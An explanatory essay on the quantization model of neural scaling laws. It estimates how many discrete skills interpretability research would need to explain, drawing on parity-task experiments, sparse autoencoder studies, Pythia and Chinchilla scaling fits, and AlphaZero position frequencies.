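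The result changes if rare skills help more per use than common ones, as when each skill predicts one particular token. At all three values of $\alpha$ in the first table, the skills that cover 90% of uses then cover only about 70% of the loss reduction. To cover 90% of the loss reduction at $\alpha = 0.34$, researchers would have to explain about 36,000 skills instead of 500.

This assumption also affects the estimate of $\alpha$, since it makes the loss curve flatter. If the models behind the 0.083 estimate had learned about a million skills, a tail exponent of about 0.125 would produce that slope. At that exponent, covering 90% of the uses in the task takes about 57 million skills rather than 600 billion. Covering 90% of the loss reduction would still take about 5 trillion, so the same curve looks much more hopeful when measured by uses but somewhat worse when measured by loss reduction.

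### Gaps that a loss curve does not reveal

All these figures assume that researchers explain the most common skills first and miss none. In practice they might miss some common ones, just as a network might fail to learn some. Michaud has calculated that missing one in every $M$ skills leaves the scaling exponent unchanged.

Suppose the missing skills are those at ranks $M$, $2M$, $3M$ and so on. Under the power law, skill $jM$ has $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$ times the frequency of skill $j$. Adding up all the missing skills therefore gives $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$ times the total for all skills, which is 1. If a network learns every other skill down to rank $n$, its mean loss is

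$$L \approx a + (b-a)\left[M^{-(\alpha+1)} + \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on $n$, so it only raises the floor that the loss approaches. The second term, the excess over that floor, still falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. If every tenth skill is missing, they account for 8.3% of uses at $\alpha = 0.083$ and 4.6% at $\alpha = 0.34$.

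Nobody knows how much of the loss on natural text is unavoidable, so a researcher who fits a scaling law to a series of networks has to estimate that amount from the fitted curve. If there were something the networks never learned, the resulting loss would look like unpredictability in the text.

The same calculation applies to a series of ever larger explanations of one model. If each explanation misses every tenth skill, the loss when it replaces the model still falls with the usual exponent, so researchers can't detect the gap from the curve's shape. In this case, though, they can measure the floor by running the original model. If the loss levels off above the original model's loss, the explanations are missing something. The difference is the amount of loss the missing skills would remove, but researchers can't tell from it which skills are missing or how many.

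### Estimating coverage from a random sample

Researchers could also estimate coverage without knowing $\alpha$ or assuming a power law at every rank. Ecologists face a similar problem when they have trapped some butterflies and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they haven't seen. I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 that he had developed with Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of types (here, species) seen exactly once, divided by the sample size.

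Suppose researchers pick 20 of a model's predictions at random and work out which skill each one relied on. Seven closed a bracket, four continued a numbered list, three repeated a name from earlier in the text and two made a verb agree with its subject. The other four each used a skill that appeared only once: recalling a capital city, converting miles to kilometres, naming a chess opening and completing a line of a hymn. The estimated share of the model's skill uses that rely on skills missing from the sample is therefore 4/20, or 20%. If the researchers explain all eight skills in the sample, they should expect to cover about 80% of the model's skill uses.

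This works because one of the 20 predictions, set aside at random, can stand in for a new one. Its skill is absent from the other 19 only if it is one of the four skills that appeared once, which has a probability of 4/20. The model's next prediction should be about as likely to use a skill that none of the 20 used.

The estimate is useful when researchers discover skills and measure coverage with the same sample. If they already have a fixed list of explained skills, they can measure coverage directly by counting how many predictions in a fresh random sample rely on skills from the list. They can also use this sample to count how many polygenic predictions the list explains in full.

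For large samples, the estimate's reliability depends on the tail of the distribution. In *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) judge an estimator by its ratio to the true unseen probability, which should approach 1 as the sample grows. Using the difference instead would be too lenient, because the unseen probability shrinks towards zero and even an estimate of zero would eventually pass. No estimator passes the ratio test for every distribution. Good-Turing can fail when frequencies fall exponentially, but it passes for power laws, where Ayed and colleagues showed that no other estimator converges at a faster rate.

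The relative error falls faster with sample size when the tail is heavier. Applied to skill frequencies, the result implies that a sample 100 times larger reduces the typical relative error about 5.6 times at $\alpha = 0.34$ and about 8.4 times at the heavier tail of $\alpha = 0.083$. A heavier tail leaves more skills that appear exactly once, which gives the estimate more data. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also gives confidence intervals for the unseen probability, again under assumptions about the distribution.

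For polygenic predictions, the quantity to estimate is slightly different. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) considers observations that can each show several features, such as a person's genome with its many variants. The unseen mass is then the expected number of new features in the next observation, which can be greater than one. As before, no estimator works for every set of frequencies, but one based on the features seen once works when the frequencies have a heavy tail.

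For example, suppose 20 predictions use ten skills each, and 16 skills appear only once. The next prediction should contain about 16/20, or 0.8, unseen skills, which is 8% of its ten uses. If the unseen skills are rare and independent, the chance that a prediction contains none of them is about $e^{-0.8}$, or 45%. Reporting only that the sample covered 92% of uses would give a much more favourable impression.

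A moderate sample could also help determine which value of $\alpha$ is closest to the truth. If a model has a billion skills and uses one per prediction, the expected Good-Turing estimate from a random sample of 10,000 predictions is about 45% for an $\alpha$ of 0.083, 18% for 0.24 and 10% for 0.34. These differences are far too large to be sampling noise.

The hard part is identifying the skills. Splitting one skill into several would raise the estimate, because more skills would appear only once, while merging different skills under one label would lower it. Researchers would also have to include the predictions they cannot explain, since they would learn little about the rest of the model from a sample limited to easy cases. Even an accurate estimate gives only the remaining share of uses, not the number of mechanisms behind it. In the billion-skill model with $\alpha = 0.083$, the last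 1% of uses involves about 435 million skills.

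## Experiments on artificial tasks with known skill frequencies

Researchers can choose the skills in an artificial task and how often each one appears. Michaud and colleagues built one such task, multitask sparse parity, to test whether learning discrete skills in order of frequency produces a smooth scaling curve.

### Multitask sparse parity

Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and its position indicates which of 500 subtasks applies. The other 100 are task bits with random values. For each subtask, the researchers picked three of the 100 task positions in advance. The correct answer is the parity of the bits at those positions, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose subtask 7 uses task positions 4, 31 and 77. If control bit 7 is 1 and the three task bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0, whatever the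 other 97 task bits are.

The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so for each subtask it has to find the right three positions among 161,700 possible triples. Finding only some of them doesn't improve its accuracy. A network that used positions 4 and 31 but not 77 would still be right only half the time, because the third bit is as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged.

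Michaud and colleagues made the frequency of the k-th subtask proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, which gives a tail exponent $\alpha$ of 0.4. Subtask 1 makes up about 35% of examples, subtask 10 about 1.4%, and subtask 500, the rarest, about 0.006%. A training batch of 20,000 examples contains roughly 6,900 from subtask 1 and one from subtask 500.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and were trained on 10,000 to 5 million examples for varying numbers of steps. Mean loss fell roughly as a power law in network width, training set size and number of steps. The loss on each individual subtask, however, stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each subtask. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting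 parameters affect which subtasks it learns.

Guessing randomly between two answers gives a loss of 1 bit. A network's mean loss is about 0.27 bits after it learns the ten most common subtasks, and about 0.065 bits after it learns the hundred most common. Those hundred are only a fifth of the subtasks, but they let the network solve nearly 94% of examples.

The abruptness is partly due to the choice of parity. Barak and colleagues had already found that when a network is trained on one sparse parity problem, its loss plateaus and then drops sharply. Multitask sparse parity shows that many abrupt changes can average out to a smooth curve, but not that networks learn natural skills abruptly.

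### Measured and predicted exponents

The exponents did not match the theory precisely. For training steps, the quantization model predicts $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, or about 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45, partly because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. The time to learn a subtask of frequency $p$ was proportional to $p^{-0.81}$ instead of $p^{-1}$, so a subtask ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as many steps.

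Putting this measured relation into the theory raises the predicted exponent to about 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. Another part of the gap probably arises because the theory sums over infinitely many subtasks, while here the loss reaches zero once the network has learned all 500. Between the 10th and 100th subtasks, this difference alone makes the loss fall as if the tail exponent were about 0.6 instead of 0.4.

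The measured data exponent was well above the prediction when $\alpha$ was small. Michaud and colleagues suspected this was because they stopped each run when the mean test loss was lowest, before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the total grew with the amount of data about as predicted. The parameter exponent was lower than $\alpha$ for heavy tails and higher for light ones. They suggested that a network's size may affect how well it trains as well as how much it can hold.

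Liu and colleagues reran the task with different settings of the Adam optimiser, and the exponents changed with the settings. With the best-performing settings, the exponents for steps and parameters tended to lie between $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and $\alpha$. A loss curve is therefore a poor guide to the tail exponent, even on a task that closely follows the theory's assumptions. A researcher who saw only the measured step exponent of 0.45 and applied the formula $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ would infer an $\alpha$ of 0.82, about twice the true value.

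Michaud and colleagues also used the task to check a method for finding skills inside a trained network. The method assumes that two predictions that rely on the same mechanism have similar gradients. They took 10,000 examples that a trained network solved almost perfectly, grouped them by gradient similarity and ranked the groups by size. Group size should have been proportional to rank to the power $-1.4$, but the measured exponent was about $-1.1$.

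Taken at face value, that slope implies an $\alpha$ of 0.1 instead of 0.4. With an unlimited list of skills, this change raises the number of skills needed for 90% coverage from about 180 to nearly 6 billion. The $\alpha$ estimate of 0.24 for a small language model came from the same method.

### Skills that depend on other skills

The subtasks of multitask sparse parity are independent. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) makes this precise by defining each skill as a function that is zero unless its control bit is on. Only one control bit is on in each input, so no two functions are nonzero on the same input, and the correlation between any two is zero.

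Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, call this independence one of the task's main limitations. In their version, compositional multitask sparse parity, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits that the active subtasks use. An atomic example has one control bit on, and its answer is the parity of three task bits. If a composite example has two control bits on and the two subtasks use different positions, the answer is the parity of six task bits.

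When one skill builds on others, frequency alone doesn't determine which a network can learn first. Suppose a composite makes up 10% of the training examples and each of its two parts makes up 1%. The quantization model would predict that the network learns the composite first. But a network starting from nothing would have to find the right set of six positions among about 1.2 billion possible sets, compared with 161,700 for each part. A network that has already learned both parts only has to combine their answers. It may therefore learn the two rare skills before the common one that builds on them. Liu and colleagues found sequential learning in a related experiment, in which one parity task depended on another.

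Composition also affects how many mechanisms there are to explain. Thirty atomic subtasks on separate bits form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. A network could handle all of these combinations with thirty parity mechanisms and one mechanism for adding up their answers. Counting each combination as a skill would then give a long list of mostly rare skills, even though understanding the 31 mechanisms would be enough to explain them all. A network could also learn common combinations separately, and then the longer list would be more accurate.

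In principle, a network can solve a composite parity as a single six-bit problem, without solving its parts separately. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes a task, hierarchical sparse parity, that rules out this shortcut. It arranges small parity problems in a tree and combines their answers with NAND, an operation that gives 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. The order of combination matters for NAND, so the tree does not reduce to one large parity. The network is still given only the input and the final answer, and nothing forces it to compute the steps in the tree's order, so knowing the tree does not establish which mechanisms the network uses.

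### How a dictionary divides its latents

Artificial data can also test tools for explaining models, such as the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how training divides a limited number of latents between common and rare features. It adapts Brill's model of how a network divides its capacity between clusters of data.

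In the simplest case, every feature is either present or absent, and one latent can represent it. A dictionary with $N$ latents then does best by covering the $N$ most common features. If the i-th feature has frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as it does for quanta. The loss here is the autoencoder's training loss, not the language model's.

Other features may vary continuously. For example, a model could represent the time of day as a position on a circle in activation space. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call such a feature a manifold. When they trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, adding latents made each one active on a shorter arc. The loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle.

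Splitting a common feature into finer pieces can lower the loss more than adding a new feature does. Suppose that giving a feature $n$ latents reduces the loss on that feature to $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta = 0.05$. If the feature appears on 10% of inputs and already has 1,000 latents, adding another lowers the mean loss by about 3.5 millionths. A latent for a new feature that appears once in a million inputs lowers it by at most one millionth.

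To find the best allocation, let feature $i$ have $n_i$ latents and minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

At the minimum, an extra latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would lower the loss. The gain for feature $i$ is approximately $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting these gains equal gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

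If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found, $D$, grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the most common features occupy a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size, and $D$ grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features, and about a third of the latents represent the most common feature.

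Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. With $\beta$ much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all represented the manifold.

How much this matters depends on how coverage is measured. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the dictionary misses 97 million features that it had room for, but they would rarely occur. Features beyond the first 3 million account for about 0.04% of all feature occurrences, compared with 0.008% for those beyond the first 100 million.

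With a heavier tail, the main limit is the dictionary's size. If $\alpha = 0.083$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the same balance of gains would leave the dictionary with about 91 million features, because even very rare features are common enough to be worth a latent. About a fifth of all feature occurrences would still involve features outside the dictionary, and that share would be about the same even if no latents went to the manifold.

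Michaud, Gorton and McGrath could not establish whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way, because nobody knows how often a model's true features occur or what shapes they have. Their experiments on artificial shapes gave mixed evidence. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling until there were at least 10,000 latents. But when the distance from the centre also varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. They consider the second case more realistic and probably the best argument against real dictionaries having this problem.

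### Dictionaries tested against known features

The allocation model assumes that features occupy separate, perpendicular parts of the activation space and that each latent represents only one of them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders without these simplifications. The benchmark generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction, and an activation is the sum of the active directions, 34 on average. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, in which a feature for a dog breed, for example, could be active only when the feature for dogs is.

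The directions overlap about as much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Overlap grows very slowly with the number of features. They calculate that even ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would have a typical largest overlap below 0.1, on a scale where identical directions score 1. The geometry of activations therefore allows an enormous number of rare features, as long as few are active at once.

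They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million activations. They matched every latent to the most similar true feature and used an F1 score to measure how well the two were active on the same inputs. The score combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features more accurately than the autoencoders did.

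The benchmark gives only indirect evidence about rare features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that very rare features are difficult to learn, but their F1 score is an average over latents, so a feature that no latent matches does not lower it. With 4,096 latents, at least 12,288 features have no latent of their own. The least common features are also not very rare. Their basic frequency is about one activation in 2,000, so the autoencoder gets roughly 100,000 examples of each. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would be 500 times rarer.

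Leaving features out can also worsen the explanation of the remaining ones. When a dictionary has fewer latents than features, training encourages latents that mix several features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. A latent for a common feature might therefore also respond to features that have no latent of their own, whereas the coverage calculations treat an explained skill as fully explained whatever else is missing.

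Autoencoders could reconstruct activations accurately and still make such errors. The ones that reconstructed activations best used matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well.

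### From artificial data to language

These experiments show that discrete skills whose frequencies follow a power law can produce smooth scaling, and that a dictionary's loss can keep falling while it misses most of the rare skills in the tail. Because the experimenters chose the skill frequencies, the results cannot show whether language has such a tail.

In multitask sparse parity, a network has either learned a subtask or not, so its losses cluster near zero and near one bit. Michaud and colleagues found no such division in the losses of the Pythia language models. This could be because predictions are polygenic, meaning that each depends on several skills, or because the models learn skills gradually. Unlike the artificial task, text has no control bits, so a language model must work out which skills a passage requires as well as how to carry them out.

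The same uncertainty limits tests of dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had no measurements from language models on which to base the number of features, the strength of their correlations or the depth of the hierarchy.

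## Measurements of skills in trained language models

Nobody chooses the skills or their frequencies in natural text, so researchers have to infer them from how trained models behave. Michaud and colleagues tried this with the Pythia models by tracking how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size, and by grouping one model's predictions according to which parameters affected them. Other researchers have tested the theory against how mean loss changes with the number of parameters and the amount of data.

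### Loss on individual tokens

The seven Pythia models in the study have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back. They trained on about 300 billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. Across the six smallest models, the mean loss on about 10 million test tokens fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so a model with ten times the parameters had about 17% less loss. The largest model did not fit the curve, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of the calculation. Kaplan and colleagues measured a similar exponent, 0.076, in 2020.

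The share of tokens with almost no loss grew with model size and during training. These tokens are the most common, but they hardly affect the mean loss. In a hypothetical sample where 60 tokens each have a loss of 0.05 bits and 40 each have a loss of 6 bits, the 60 tokens contribute only 3 of the 243 bits. The exponent of 0.083 mostly reflects progress on tokens that the models still predict badly.

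Michaud and colleagues also plotted the loss on single tokens against model size. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one size. More typically, it fell at several sizes, which is equally consistent with gradual learning and with predictions that use several skills.

### Abrupt gains and random seeds

Even the abrupt curves are weak evidence for discrete skills. The Pythia models in the study increase in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average from one to the next, so a gradual gain between two neighbouring sizes can look like a jump. The published curves were also extreme examples, and with 10 million tokens, some curves will look like steps by chance.

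Chance can affect the results because each size had only one training run. A run starts from random parameters, which depend on a number called the seed, and two runs with different seeds can have different losses on the same token. Michaud and colleagues noted that several runs at each size would allow a better test. In a later check with several seeds, many apparently abrupt gains were only partial and depended on the seed.

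Dependence on the seed is mainly evidence against the idea that all networks learn the same skills in the same order. Each network could still learn a skill abruptly. Suppose five networks of the same size differ only in their seeds, and learning a skill lowers the loss on a token from 5 bits to 1. If three of the five have learned it, their average loss is 2.6 bits. As the networks grow and more of them learn the skill, the average can fall smoothly even if each network improves abruptly. Partial gains are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which a prediction needs one skill and the network either has it or doesn't.

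A related dispute is about abilities that seem to appear suddenly on benchmarks. Wei and colleagues collected examples in 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the metric could make the improvement look sudden. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95. Its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly on a graph of test scores, although the model improved steadily at predicting each token.

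This objection means that sudden gains on benchmarks can't count as evidence for discrete skills until someone has checked the underlying probabilities. It does not directly apply to the Pythia curves, which show the loss on single tokens rather than scores for complete answers.

### Grouping predictions by gradient

To look for skills inside a language model, Michaud and colleagues used the gradient method that they also checked on multitask sparse parity. They call it "quanta discovery from gradients". It is expensive, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model:

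1. They selected 10,000 tokens from The Pile to which the model had given a probability above about 90%. They left out tokens the model could have copied from a matching phrase earlier in the passage, because these were very common and the method had trouble grouping them.
2. For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss, using only the parameters in the attention and feed-forward blocks.
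3. They scaled all the gradients to the same length and measured the angle between every pair, about 50 million pairs in all. A smaller angle meant a higher similarity.
4. They gave the similarities to a spectral clustering algorithm, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that similar items tend to end up together. The examples they published came from a run with 400 groups.

Many of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for the same reason. One cluster contained many different tokens that each continued a numerical sequence, and another contained line breaks. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, the method found a cluster for "time" after "Once upon a" and one for the comma after phrases such as "All of a sudden". Michaud and colleagues point out that the clusters are examples of skills and don't explain the mechanisms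 behind them.

If each cluster represents one skill, its size should indicate how often the model uses that skill. The loss curve gives a tail exponent of $\alpha = 0.083$, so cluster size should fall with rank along a slope of $-1.08$ on a log-log plot. Michaud and colleagues did not know the right number of clusters, so they tried many values and measured the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about $-1.24$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.24$.

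They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which is enough to cover the difference from the prediction. They based that estimate on a simulation with 1,000 artificial skills of known frequency, where the measured slope tracked the true one with errors of around 0.2. The error on multitask sparse parity was larger, at about 0.3, and made the measured slope too shallow. If the method did the same for Pythia, the true slope would be steeper than $-1.24$ and further from the prediction.

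The choice of tokens could also bias the estimate. A fact that raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 50% is very useful, but the sample would exclude that word because its probability is below 90%. The 19-million-parameter model also likely learned the fewest rare skills. The algorithm puts each token in only one cluster, even though most tokens seem to need several skills. Michaud and colleagues chose easy tokens partly because they expected each to depend on a single skill, but they consider the assumption of one skill per token unrealistic.

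Ten thousand tokens is also a small sample for measuring how often rare skills are used. If skill use followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.24$, only about seven tokens would rely on the 100th most common skill, and the thousandth would probably not appear at all. The slope therefore comes from ranks with very little data on each skill. The clusters are better evidence that a model has many recognisable skills than that the frequencies of those skills follow a particular power law.

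### The loss floor and the tail exponent

The exponent of 0.083 has a different problem. In the quantization model, the power law applies only to the loss above a floor, which is presumably above zero because text is partly unpredictable. But Michaud and colleagues describe the mean loss itself as a power law and mention no floor in their fit.

Suppose the loss is $L = E + AN^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the floor and $N$ is the number of parameters. The slope of the whole loss on a log-log plot is then

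$$-\frac{d\log L}{d\log N} = \alpha\,\frac{L-E}{L}.$$

The apparent exponent is $\alpha$ times the share of the loss above the floor. If half of the Pythia models' loss were unavoidable, a measured slope of 0.083 would mean $\alpha$ was about 0.17. If three quarters were unavoidable, $\alpha$ would be about 0.33.

The Chinchilla models show how large the effect can be. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of 1.69 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and a parameter exponent of 0.34. With unlimited data, their formula gives a loss of 2.48 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.05 nats for one with a billion. A straight line between those two points on a log-log plot has a slope of 0.082, almost the same as the Pythia exponent.

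The estimates of 0.083 and 0.34 may therefore come from similar curves fitted in different ways, even though they imply 600 billion and 500 skills, respectively, for 90% coverage. A curve with a floor should bend as models grow. On the Chinchilla formula, the slope falls from 0.11 to 0.06 between 100 million and a billion parameters. The results for the first six Pythia models looked straight enough for Michaud and colleagues to fit a single power law, but the seventh and largest model did not fit it. That one misfit does not establish a floor, since the model could have departed from the trend for other reasons.

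### Parameter and data exponents compared

Another way to check the quantization model is to convert each measured exponent into the tail exponent $\alpha$ it implies. A data or step exponent of $\alpha_D$ implies $\alpha = \alpha_D/(1-\alpha_D)$, which should match the parameter exponent. The last column of the table gives the implied values of $\alpha$.

| Measurement | Exponent | Loss floor | Implied $\alpha$ |
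|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parameters | 0.083 | None mentioned | 0.083 |
| Pythia, training steps | 0.037 to 0.06 | None mentioned | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla original fit, parameters | 0.34 | Fitted | 0.34 |
| Chinchilla original fit, data | 0.285 | Fitted | 0.40 |
| Chinchilla refit, parameters | 0.35 | Fitted | 0.35 |
| Chinchilla refit, data | 0.37 | Fitted | 0.59 |

On the artificial parity task, the loss fell faster with training steps than the theory predicted. In the Pythia models it fell more slowly, with exponents of 0.037 to 0.06 instead of the predicted 0.077. This could be because a small model's capacity also limits its loss, so more training brings less improvement once the model has little room for further skills.

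The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues contradicts the predicted relation, so the result for Chinchilla depends on which fit is right. Their reanalysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), used 240 data points, while the original study used more than 400. They fitted the formula to 4,000 random resamples of these points to see how much each constant could vary. Their floor and data exponent differed significantly from the original values, but their parameter exponent did not. The floor and data exponent are hard to separate because a curve with a higher floor and a steeper decline toward it can fit the same losses.

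The refit may count against only part of the theory. The Chinchilla models mostly trained on fresh text rather than repeating a fixed dataset, so the number of training steps may have determined which skills they learned. If so, roughly equal exponents would fit the Domino model, which has the same long tail. Liu and colleagues cited the refit as more in line with the Domino model.

Michaud and colleagues compared earlier studies of other networks and found no clear overall pattern, although most of the results from Rosenfeld and colleagues had a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, as the theory predicts.

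### A joint law for parameters and data

The theory also makes a prediction about how parameters and data interact. The Chinchilla formula is a sum of separate terms:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}.$$

According to this formula, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. But if training consists of learning skills, extra text should help a large model more, because a small one has no room for the additional skills.

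Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on models trained repeatedly on the same text, in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They used five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four datasets, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best number of passes through the data, learning rate and weight decay (a setting that discourages large parameter values). Larger models benefited more from having more text, contrary to the Chinchilla formula.

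They then tried a formula based on Michaud's 2026 reassessment of the theory:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens. The expression in brackets is the inverse of the number of skills learned. When either data or parameters are unlimited, this number grows as in the original theory. When both are limited, the formula combines the two limits. For example, if a network has room for a million skills and its data are sufficient for a million, the formula predicts that it learns half a million.

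That is a strong assumption about how the two limits combine, so Xu and colleagues added a constant that controls how much one limit interferes with the other. They call the resulting formula SoftQ. One value of the constant gives the quanta formula, and larger values bring the prediction in the example closer to a million.

The table compares these formulas with Chinchilla's and with one that Muennighoff and colleagues designed for repeated data. The errors are root-mean-square differences between predicted and actual loss, in nats. For the held-out test, Xu and colleagues fitted each formula to the three smaller datasets and predicted the losses for the largest. The last column uses separate experiments by Kim and colleagues.

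| Formula | Fitted constants | Error on all 20 results | Error on held-out results | Error on Kim and colleagues' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta formula has one constant fewer than Chinchilla's but had about half the error on the first two tests, so its success isn't due to extra flexibility. The experiments also suit the theory's argument about data, which concerns networks that go through a fixed dataset many times. But the experiments are small by current standards, and Xu and colleagues list the limited number of parameters and tokens as a weakness.

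The results are better evidence that parameters and data interact than that models learn discrete skills. Kaplan and colleagues used a formula with such an interaction in 2020 without assuming any skills. *Skaling* (2026) combines that approach with Chinchilla's exponents. On a set of training results called Farseer, its formula accounted for 99.8% of the variation in loss, compared with 99.5% for Chinchilla's. Its error in extrapolating to larger models was also about two thirds lower. SoftQ and the quanta formula also assume the predicted relation between the two exponents. To test it, researchers would have to refit SoftQ with both exponents free and see whether the relation still held.

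SoftQ's fitted data exponent of 0.125 implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.14. At that value, covering 90% of the skill uses in the whole task would take about 6 million skills. The fit's floor is only 0.31 nats, far below Chinchilla's 1.69, but the two needn't agree because the studies used different text and tokenized it differently. However, SoftQ's floor depends on a long extrapolation, because it is 2.5 nats below the loss of about 2.8 nats that the fit predicts for an unlimited model trained on the largest dataset. A higher floor would probably go with a larger $\alpha$.

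### Frequencies in board games

In board games, researchers can count how often each position occurs instead of inferring it from a loss curve. AlphaZero is an algorithm that learns games by playing against itself. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied AlphaZero networks of different sizes that played Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the k-th most common position was roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.

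Much of this pattern comes from the structure of the games. Every game starts from the same position and then branches, so early positions recur often while most late ones are rare. When Neumann and Gros simulated players who chose moves at random, the frequencies still followed an approximate power law, so a long tail can arise without any human preference for particular moves.

For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared each network's estimate of who would win with the result of perfect play. The estimates were generally most accurate for common positions, and larger networks did better. The accuracy on common positions was surprising because they were the hardest to analyse. They tend to come early in the game, and a conventional solver took far longer to work them out. The networks had apparently learned them well because those positions came up so often.

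However, the error rose smoothly with rank, whereas the simplest quantization model predicts a sudden step between positions a network has learned and positions it has not. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because positions are not independent skills. A network that learns to block three in a row, for instance, can use that skill in thousands of positions. Also, if each position were a separate skill, the measured frequencies would correspond to an $\alpha$ between $-0.2$ and 0, but the theory requires $\alpha$ to be positive.

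They also changed the distribution of positions by varying how often AlphaZero chose moves other than the one it rated best. When it chose fewer such moves, the tail became steeper, and the exponent relating playing strength to network size also changed. This supports a connection between frequencies and scaling, but the relation was curved, while the quantization model predicts a straight line. At the settings with the least variety, a few popular sequences of moves produced 75% to 90% of all positions, so it was hard to tell how much the tail mattered.

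In Oware and checkers, larger networks played worse beyond a certain size. How often a position comes up in these games is a poor guide to how much it matters. Many different games lead to the same few endings, so some late positions are very common even though they have little effect on who wins. The larger networks judged these late positions better and the more important early ones worse.

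## Feature frequencies and missing features in learned dictionaries

Once researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations, they can count how often each latent is active and check whether a particular concept has one. A missing latent is harder to interpret, because the model may have no such feature or the autoencoder may have failed to learn it.

### The rarest concepts a dictionary finds

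In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on activations from a single point halfway through Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The team called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

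| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Some of the "dead" latents may just be very rare. A latent that activates once in 10 million tokens on average will often not activate at all in a sample of that size.

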